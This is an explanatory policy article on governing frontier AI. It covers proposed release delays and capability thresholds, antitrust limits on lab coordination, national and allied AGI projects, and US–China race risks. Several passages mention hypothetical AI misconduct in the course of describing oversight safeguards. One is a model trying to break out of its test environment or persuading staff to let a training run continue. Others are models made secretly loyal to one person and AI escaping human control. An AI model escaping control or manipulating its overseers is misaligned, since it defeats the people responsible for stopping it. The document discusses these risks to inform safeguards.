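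The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait of 14 days and may lengthen it. In the 120-day example, the new model would still be available for 106 days, so the company loses little. Anthropic exempts work on safety and security, but, as the blog Tech Trenches complains, it decides for itself which research is exempt. Safety work is hard to separate from other research, since a tool that finds mistakes in training code may make the next model both safer and more capable.

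Legal requirements might not be strict either. thezvi thinks a determined company could probably evade any rules for risk reports. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and keeps another as its actual policy. He supports audits for the same reason, but wants to know what would happen to a company that failed one.

Congress has not passed any such law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses in January, so a new majority will decide what to do with the proposal.

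### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI's memo appeared a few hours after Amodei's second essay. It starts from the premise that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. OpenAI therefore wants to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and to raise that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, OpenAI would concentrate on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

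Limits of this kind require a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better, alongside other tests. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that came next. For example, if the model gave the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

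Companies can't compare these scores directly, because their models split text into different pieces. Suppose two models predict a whole passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 16 per piece, the second will have one of about 6.3. Companies could correct for this by agreeing on a text and calculating perplexity per character, but they would still have to trust one another's figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

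The memo doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or who would check compliance and punish a breach. Diario TI sees this as the main difference between the two companies, since OpenAI relies on an agreement between developers and Amodei on the law. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because OpenAI has also sought government involvement. At the United Nations Security Council in September, Altman called for national and international standards, and OpenAI asked the American government to lead an effort on global ones. Amodei has also welcomed the use of perplexity as a step toward a common measure.

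### A promise to stop competing

The oldest and most far-reaching commitment is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would negotiate the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

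The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a somewhat lower bar than essentially all such work. Even so, the trigger is hard to apply. OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chance of success, largely without seeing its unreleased models, and then decide whether it approved of the rival's values. Since the leading American models are about equally capable, OpenAI could also say that no other project would finish before its own.

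OpenAI still had the charter on its website in 2025, but it has never publicly invoked the clause. Its memo of November 2026 does not repeat the promise, and says that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they work on common standards. It is unclear whether the company would still honour the clause, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it. If "assisting" meant a merger, American authorities could also challenge it under the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

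### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, as illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

A company that delays its own model independently faces little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint delay as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause. In September Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". *4 Paths To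 AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) recounts that he asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits.

A good safety argument might not protect such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful. The argument for pacing, that competition makes companies careless, is close to that assumption.

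The authorities have reason to be suspicious of joint safety work too. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, which had cooperated for years on equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. It accused them of using the arrangement to delay the equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

Competitors have more freedom to share technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, stated that companies could generally exchange data on cyber threats. The statement covered technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, output or business plans. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, reports of AI incidents, weaknesses in models and malicious uses resemble the data that the agencies accepted, while discussions of capabilities, release dates, spending on training or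 the pace of innovation come much closer to what they forbid.

A single message can contain both kinds of information. Anthropic could probably tell OpenAI that a certain prompt makes models write malicious code. If it added that its next model, due in March, could find such prompts on its own, it would also reveal a capability and a release date. The two companies' 2025 tests look fairly safe by this standard because they covered products already on sale. OpenAI's thresholds look riskier because companies that agreed not to cross one would be agreeing to limit how capable their products can be. Amodei's legislation would largely avoid this problem, because if Congress imposed a 60-day wait, each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need its rivals' consent.

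Officials from both parties reacted coolly to the idea of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety, so no exemption is needed.

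Kanter's answer is reassuring for the Frontier Model Forum but does little for Amodei, who wants to discuss limits on pace. In September, the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety. It can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue. But the Mondaq analysis notes that guidance binds only the agency that issues it, so customers, competitors and state governments could still sue. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Only Congress can create a true exemption. An existing law on joint research relaxes these rules for companies that register a project, but Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial.

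An American exemption would also have no effect abroad. The European Union's main competition rule expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, although it exempts some that benefit consumers.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that keep others out. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting those companies write them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. He concludes that the industry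 can't be trusted to restrain itself.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford the new obligations. It also questions the evaluators' independence. According to the magazine, the evaluator METR gets part of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

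The Accenture contract gives an idea of the costs. It comes to $100 million every six months, or about 0.6 per cent of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic took in over six months in early 2026. The same contract would take 20 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in $1 billion a year. But no proposal requires every company to spend that much, and a newcomer training a frontier model would already need billions for compute. The burden would matter more if the rules also covered companies well behind the frontier, or developers who publish their model weights and so can't control how others use them.

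Amodei mentions in his first essay that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when it advocates regulation. The terms he proposed in November are a better defence than his denial. They would let states pass stricter laws than Congress and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI replies that it wants many companies to succeed and that common standards must allow for different technical approaches.

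Both replies leave open who should write the rules. The Mondaq analysis advises companies that cooperate on safety to keep the project narrow, make their business decisions independently and check whether they are excluding anyone. The Standards Authority could apply this advice by giving smaller companies such as Cohere a say in the tests they would have to pass.

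## A single national project

The companies' voluntary agreements give nobody the power to punish a breach. A government that ran AGI development itself would have that power. Most writing on national projects concerns the United States, where most of the leading frontier developers are based. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

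### The case for one project

Security is perhaps the best argument for government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. RAND grades security on a scale from SL1 to SL5. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company in 2024 had reached SL3, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a state requires SL4 or SL5. Companies have improved their security since then, but a government can also offer security clearances and counter-intelligence.

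A merged project could also pool its compute. Suppose three companies have equal numbers of chips and each needs 120 days to train a similar model. Together they could train one in about 40 days, if training speed rose in proportion to the number of chips. They could also train it on a third of the chips over the full 120 days and use the rest for safety research.

A single authority could set one standard for when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious company was overtaking it. A government project would have no domestic competitor, and Congress would know whom to hold responsible for a mistake.

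Finally, the country might gain a larger lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note sceptical of centralisation overall, explains how moving faster early on could reduce racing later. A country that is a year ahead can pause development for six months at a dangerous moment and still be in front.

The Manhattan Project is an imperfect model for a national AI project. It was a government programme, but private contractors did much of the work. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium reactors at Hanford. The atomic bomb had no commercial market, whereas AI companies already have customers, foreign shareholders and competitors who know roughly how to build the same thing. The Manhattan Project was also smaller, costing about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, which is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has committed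 to chips and servers.

### Routes to a national project

Nationalisation would give the government the most control. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. After some readers took this as a call for a bailout, he explained in a second article, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that he wanted the government to seize the companies.

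American law makes confiscation difficult. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, and compensation for SpaceX alone could exceed a trillion dollars. A president would probably also need authorization from Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Even after a lawful purchase, the researchers could resign.

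Some also object in principle. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution leads to the same calls for central management in the name of safety or jobs. This pattern is a reason to ask for specific evidence, but it doesn't show that the calls are wrong this time.

A government can gain influence more cheaply by buying part of a company. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the US government now owns stakes in 40 companies, and describes them as bids for control with no plan for selling the shares. *Why we need a TVA for AI* (Kim) reports that others propose golden shares, which would let a government veto a decision that threatened public safety. A veto could stop a dangerous release, but it wouldn't pool compute or merge research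 teams.

The government could also leave the companies in private hands and hire them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and to put them ahead of other work. It also gives the president some control over the distribution of scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use these powers to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and plans to train a model on 60,000 of them for 100 days. If the government claimed 70,000 of the chips, training on the remaining 30,000 would take about 200 days, even if the company stopped serving its customers.

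The Act doesn't transfer ownership of a company, and its power to give contracts priority doesn't extend to employment contracts, so it can't force a researcher to stay. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act might permit a near-monopoly on compute but notes that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Most of the Act is temporary, so a project that depended on it would need Congress to keep renewing it.

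A public-private partnership would avoid much of this conflict, because companies would join voluntarily in return for money, compute or security. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, funded several companies and left them in competition. The government could do the same with AI, but it would give up some of the benefits of a merger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a partnership that includes allies, which it expects to be safer and more legitimate than a project run by companies or one state.

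### Safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a centralised US AGI project less dangerous if it happens. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

| Feature | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| Reports to leaders at fixed intervals, after large increases in compute and when certain abilities appear | Leaders hear of a threat too late |
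| Emergency pauses | A dangerous training run continues while staff seek permission to stop it |
| A board with legal authority over major technical decisions | Managers approve their own risky plans |
| Internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk | Safeguards only appear to work, or ambition distorts the estimates |
| A division for intelligence and crisis planning | The project races an imaginary rival or mishandles a crisis |
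| Research on verifying treaties | The country wants to stop but can't check whether others have stopped |
| Limits on automated research | AI makes progress faster than people can supervise it |

In an emergency, even a junior researcher could have a training run stopped. Toyota similarly lets any factory worker stop the production line. If the researcher noticed a model trying to break out of its test environment, she would contact a designated colleague, who would halt the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model couldn't persuade him to let it continue. The researcher might then have an hour to justify the pause to the auditors and the risk team. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt.

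The board would consist of civilian experts. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for it is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from the same party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, hers could forbid the project to proceed. The technical team would have to present a safety case (an argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe enough) before training a model, after the first stage of training and before using the model internally. A supermajority of the board would have to agree.

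Warnings also have to travel quickly. In its first year, the American government's CRITIC system for urgent intelligence cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version for dangerous AI capabilities, with regular drills. Automated research would strain such a system. If AI made research 30 times faster, one month would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now, and staff would need about 30 times as many hours to review it. She therefore wants a hard limit on the acceleration.

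Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A government that started the project to win a race may find that hard to accept. She also writes relatively little about abuse of power. Her design includes a plan for responding to an attempted coup by people inside the project, but she leaves the wider risk of concentrated power to others.

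### What the Genesis Mission builds

The Genesis Mission has some of the features of a national AGI project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House executive order that established it, describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of building an American Science and Security Platform. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the mission links federal supercomputers, secure cloud networks, scientific data, AI models for science and automated laboratories. An AI model might propose an experiment, have a robotic laboratory run it, and use the result to plan the next one.

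Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists the order's six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. McKenzie (2025) reports that the Energy Department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. In July 2026 the mission expanded to 20 federal agencies, and its list of scientific challenges grew from 26 to 33. One new challenge is to speed up the design of weapons components, so the work is partly military. The Defense Department expects to contribute more than $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

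Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026. It plans to contribute $500 million over five years, which the United States intends to match, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, quantum information and new materials. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* explains that the sums include computing, data, facilities and expertise as well as cash. In June the two countries were still discussing how to share important data.

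The mission is less like an AGI project than the administration's language can make it sound. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 12 awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. The funded projects include a simulation of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures and tools for designing enzymes. These projects apply AI to particular scientific problems, and some train specialised models, but none aims to build AGI.

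The mission is also small compared with frontier development. Japan's share is $100 million a year, less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article, says that leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of compute to the mission, but they still own their models and compete with one another. If Washington decided to build AGI, it could use the mission's laboratories and industry contacts, but it would need a different mandate and far more money.

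### One western project or several

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares one western project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power. A merger would reduce competition between western companies, but perhaps by less than expected, because teams inside the project could still compete. Regulation could also restrain separate companies without a merger. Like Amodei, Forethought thinks competition can improve safety, for example when companies scrutinise each other's models.

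The effect on the race with China depends largely on the American lead. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 33, a lead of nine months. If pooling compute saves the United States four months, its lead grows to 13. But if China responds by merging its own projects and saves six months, the lead shrinks to seven. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had centralised development to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a large lead.

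A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for security. But it would also be a more attractive target, and some security risks grow with the number of people who have access. At the same illustrative risk as before, 1 per cent per person per year, three companies that each give 50 people access to the weights have about a 78 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year. A merged project with the same 150 people has the same chance, and a leak would expose its best model. Restricting access to 50 people would lower the chance to about 40 per cent. Keeping all 150 but cutting each person's risk to 0.2 per cent through better vetting would lower it to about 26 per cent. The government could also require both measures at separate companies.

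Forethought is most worried about the concentration of power. If the project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover wrongdoing, such as making AI models secretly loyal to one person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall further behind it. The government and the project would probably be less independent of each other, because one president can work much more closely with one project than with five. Together these changes could make a coup easier.

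The project might limit the danger by training and testing the basic models, then sharing slightly weaker versions with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. But Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A monopoly that shares its models only because of a policy can change the policy, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive. Hastings-Woodhouse's board has the same problem, because its authority would depend on the government being willing to obey it.

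Some people accept these objections but expect centralisation anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that two projects can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it. If each project costs $500 billion and total revenue is $1.2 trillion, two equal competitors would each earn $600 billion and make a profit. The government could also be heavily involved through defence contracts without merging the projects.

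Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good, but it stresses that the answer is very unclear. It thinks how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. Forethought could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if regulation fails to restrain competing companies, or if China can't speed up as much as the United States.

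The judgement also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. The authors put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many other researchers do. Suppose a single project reduced that risk by a fifth but added three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent should oppose the merger, because it would remove only two points of that risk, while someone who puts it at 40 per cent should support the merger, because it would remove eight. Forethought does not expect a single project to reduce the risk significantly.

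### Three dangers of a national race

A well-designed national project might still provoke another country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would create three dangers. The first is that the United States could lose. At most one country can win, and an American programme that provoked a Chinese one might turn a comfortable lead into a close contest.

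The second danger is war. Governments can't count an AI system's capabilities as they can missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances of winning. If one side feared that superintelligence would let the other find its nuclear submarines or shoot down all its missiles, it might attack while it still could. Faster weapons would also leave less time to think and might tempt governments to automate nuclear launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

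The third danger, loss of control over AI itself, has no parallel in earlier arms races and would be a disaster for the winner as well as the loser. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or higher. A race rewards neglect of safety, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

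The authors doubt that China is now racing toward superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they attribute much of the talk of a race to American companies and officials. The US government has not consistently acted like a competitor either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. But a secret Chinese project would be difficult to see, so public behaviour is limited evidence.

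### If China races anyway

Supporters of a national project reply that American restraint won't stop China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, so that it could use part of its lead for safety work and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He feared that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. The political scientist Graham Allison also expects a fierce rivalry and believes the United States can win it.

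Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to wait while the United States builds a decisive weapon, and then to accept American terms. An American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home. They add that the plan works only if the winner uses its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They recommend sharing safety research instead, even with rivals. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

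Sharing would reduce the risk of an accident in China but wouldn't address the fear of a Chinese victory. That fear is a reason to protect the American lead, but if Forethought is right about security, several well-guarded companies could do that without a merger. The case for a single project is stronger if only the government can keep the weights safe, or if China can't respond by centralising its own development.

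Much therefore depends on how close China is, and a project has a motive to exaggerate the threat. An inflated estimate would encourage haste, as the mistaken fear of a German bomb did during the Manhattan Project. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep the intelligence division separate from the teams that build AGI. She gives the example of R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It caused panic in the United States, although later analysis suggested that its performance was predictable from existing trends. If the division found that China was far behind, the project could slow down. If the project had to stop because its own models were too dangerous, her plan is to tell China, show it evidence of the danger and propose a treaty.

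## A project of allied democracies

An American AGI project would depend on machines and chips that only a few allied countries can make. Two researchers have designed projects that the United States would lead and other democracies would join as partners. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modeled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an allied public-private partnership modeled on the F-35 fighter aircraft program.

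### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network without foreign partners, because it led the world in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why it shared control anyway. President Kennedy wanted a quick success after the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961. His government also hoped to win over developing countries, which would have been harder with a network that looked like an American possession. Finally, the government wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. The satellites AT&T planned would have flown in lower orbits, needed more expensive ground stations and mainly connected rich countries.

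In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to build a global communications satellite system together with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. The Americans had kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they expected both to demand one vote per country.

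The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota that fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The members expected to spend $200 million, so a country with a 2 per cent quota would pay $4 million, own 2 per cent of the satellites and cast 2 votes out of 100. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of telephone traffic. These included American domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii, which helped to give the United States a quota of 60.1 per cent.

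With that share the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. But on fourteen important matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least some of the Europeans had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes for some of these matters, so the Europeans could no longer block a decision on them. Forethought notes that the members made most decisions unanimously.

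COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought presents this as evidence that governments can set up a joint project quickly. The negotiations were fast, but the interim agreement had aimed for global coverage by late 1967, so the network was about two years late.

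The United States secured favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a weak position at first and hope for a stronger one later. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim agreement did. It took effect in 1973, three years behind schedule. It capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, removed COMSAT as manager after a transition and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors had taken much of its business and the Cold War had ended.

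### Where the likeness to AI fails

Forethought concedes that AGI would matter far more to militaries than communications satellites did. Militaries could run their own classified satellites and leave Intelsat to civilians, but the same AI model might design both a vaccine and a weapon. Intelsat's members also had free access to all its inventions and technical data, while an AGI project could hardly share its model weights so freely.

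Governments also know less about AI than they knew about satellites. The American government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the rockets, whereas private companies now own almost all the advanced chips and employ most of the experts. The allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964, which could win them better terms but also make the negotiations longer.

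The promise to renegotiate is harder to apply to AGI. MacAskill's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. But AGI might speed up research and widen the American lead. The allies would then renegotiate when the United States needed them least, so they would be wise to ask for more in the interim agreement than the Europeans did.

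Washington's motive for sharing the network may not carry over to AI either. Kennedy saw sharing it as part of the propaganda victory, and he wanted to do so before any ally had put much pressure on him. An administration that sees AI mainly as a race for dominance has less to gain from appearing generous.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

The plan has nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China will be more likely to join later. Taiwan and China could both buy shares as ordinary members, as could other governments and large companies, but only governments would vote.

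The United States would buy 52 per cent of the shares, and the eight smaller founders would buy 15 per cent between them. The project would sell a further 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs and reserve 10 per cent for countries that follow its rules. If it had to raise $1 trillion and gave the reserved shares away, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the smaller founders $167 billion and later investors $256 billion. The smaller founders would pay an average of $21 billion each, which would be much harder for New Zealand than for Germany.

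The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and own the models they developed. It would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise take place. Governments could help by ordering chips years in advance, commissioning power plants and waiving planning rules.

MacAskill is willing to accept that larger runs would bring AGI sooner in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that AI systems will probably do much of the safety research once they are good enough, so extra time would be more useful after that point than before it.

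Members would also restrict training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training), about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Anyone in a member country who wanted to exceed it would need the project's approval and have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. A company might get permission to train a large model for medicine, for example. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved. Countries outside the project would also have to respect the limit or lose access to AI-related trade.

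Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project whose core idea is that allies influence only a few important decisions while the United States runs it day to day. Safeguards against an American takeover would include dividing the model weights among the founders and giving them switches to shut down the data centres.

### Belfield's partnership and the F-35

Belfield compares his proposal to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35. The United States led the programme, the American company Lockheed Martin was the main contractor, and allies including the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway shared the costs. The partners belonged to three tiers, which reflected how much a country paid, how much technology it received, whether its companies could bid for subcontracts and how soon it got the aircraft.

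An AI project could use similar tiers. Suppose one ally contributes $20 billion and another $2 billion. The larger contributor might receive model weights for a licensed operator on its own territory, while the smaller one might use the same model over the internet. Belfield considers both forms of access and compares the licensed operators to nuclear power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant under inspection.

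The F-35 programme also shows the risks of a joint project. Belfield puts its initial research and development at $400 billion, which seems high unless it includes buying aircraft, and acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Delays would do more harm to an AI project, because a model that arrived five years late would be obsolete, while an air force can still use a late fighter. Partners also depend on the leader's goodwill. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air defences, although Turkish companies made parts for the aircraft.

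To limit the amount at stake, Belfield would build the partnership in five phases:

1. The governments agree on funding, sites and private partners. They order the next generation of chips in advance, because other customers will already have bought the current one.
2. A pilot project builds a data centre and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments before training and tests throughout.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partners pay for a larger data centre and model. They face a new decision of this kind every one or two years.
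4. The partnership absorbs the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers sell it their best chips first, or for a time exclusively, so other developers have to join or build smaller models.
5. The partnership reaches agreements with adversaries, who may monitor its work but not join it.

The fourth phase does not formally ban private development, but exclusive chip sales could have almost the same effect. After training a model, the partnership could sell the used chips to licensed operators and buy newer ones.

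| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Initial members | Nine states, without Taiwan | The United States and other democracies, probably with Taiwan |
| Money | Shares for governments and companies | Contributions from governments and private investors |
| Final say | The United States on most matters | The United States, after consulting its partners |
| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | In the United States |
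| Training outside the project | Only below a limit or with approval | Smaller models, for lack of the best chips |
| China | Possible member | Possible party to agreements, but not a member |

Choosing where to put the data centres means balancing efficiency against trust. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when researchers spread the work across several sites. At that rate, a 90-day run would take between five and seven months, although the result may not apply to much larger models. A site in the United States would be easier to guard, but the other members would have to trust the country that physically controlled the chips.

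### How Belfield ranks the alternatives

Belfield ranks an allied project against private and national ones on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves can't obtain the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | It releases a model only after showing that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
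| Non-adversarial | It avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It is unlikely to cause a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Its owners are unlikely to abuse their power | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one author's judgements. They put the allied project first on five properties but don't show by how much. Adding up the ranks would give every property the same weight and count other countries' fears twice, since those fears are often the cause of both a race and a conflict.

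The allied project ranks last on feasibility, and if it is unlikely to happen, its other advantages may matter less than modest improvements to existing companies. Its ranking on misuse also depends on how much influence the allies have. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions and the allies to rely on complaining or leaving. The partnership he describes might therefore restrain an American president only slightly more than a national project would.

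### What Washington would gain

Sharing costs was a better argument for an allied project in 2024 than it is now. Belfield wrote that spending hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company". Anthropic alone has since committed that much to chips and servers. As long as private investors pay, the US government has little reason to ask allies for money. The argument would become stronger again if the largest training runs became too expensive even for AI companies. Belfield adds that several governments could then share the debt, so no country would have to take the whole risk alone.

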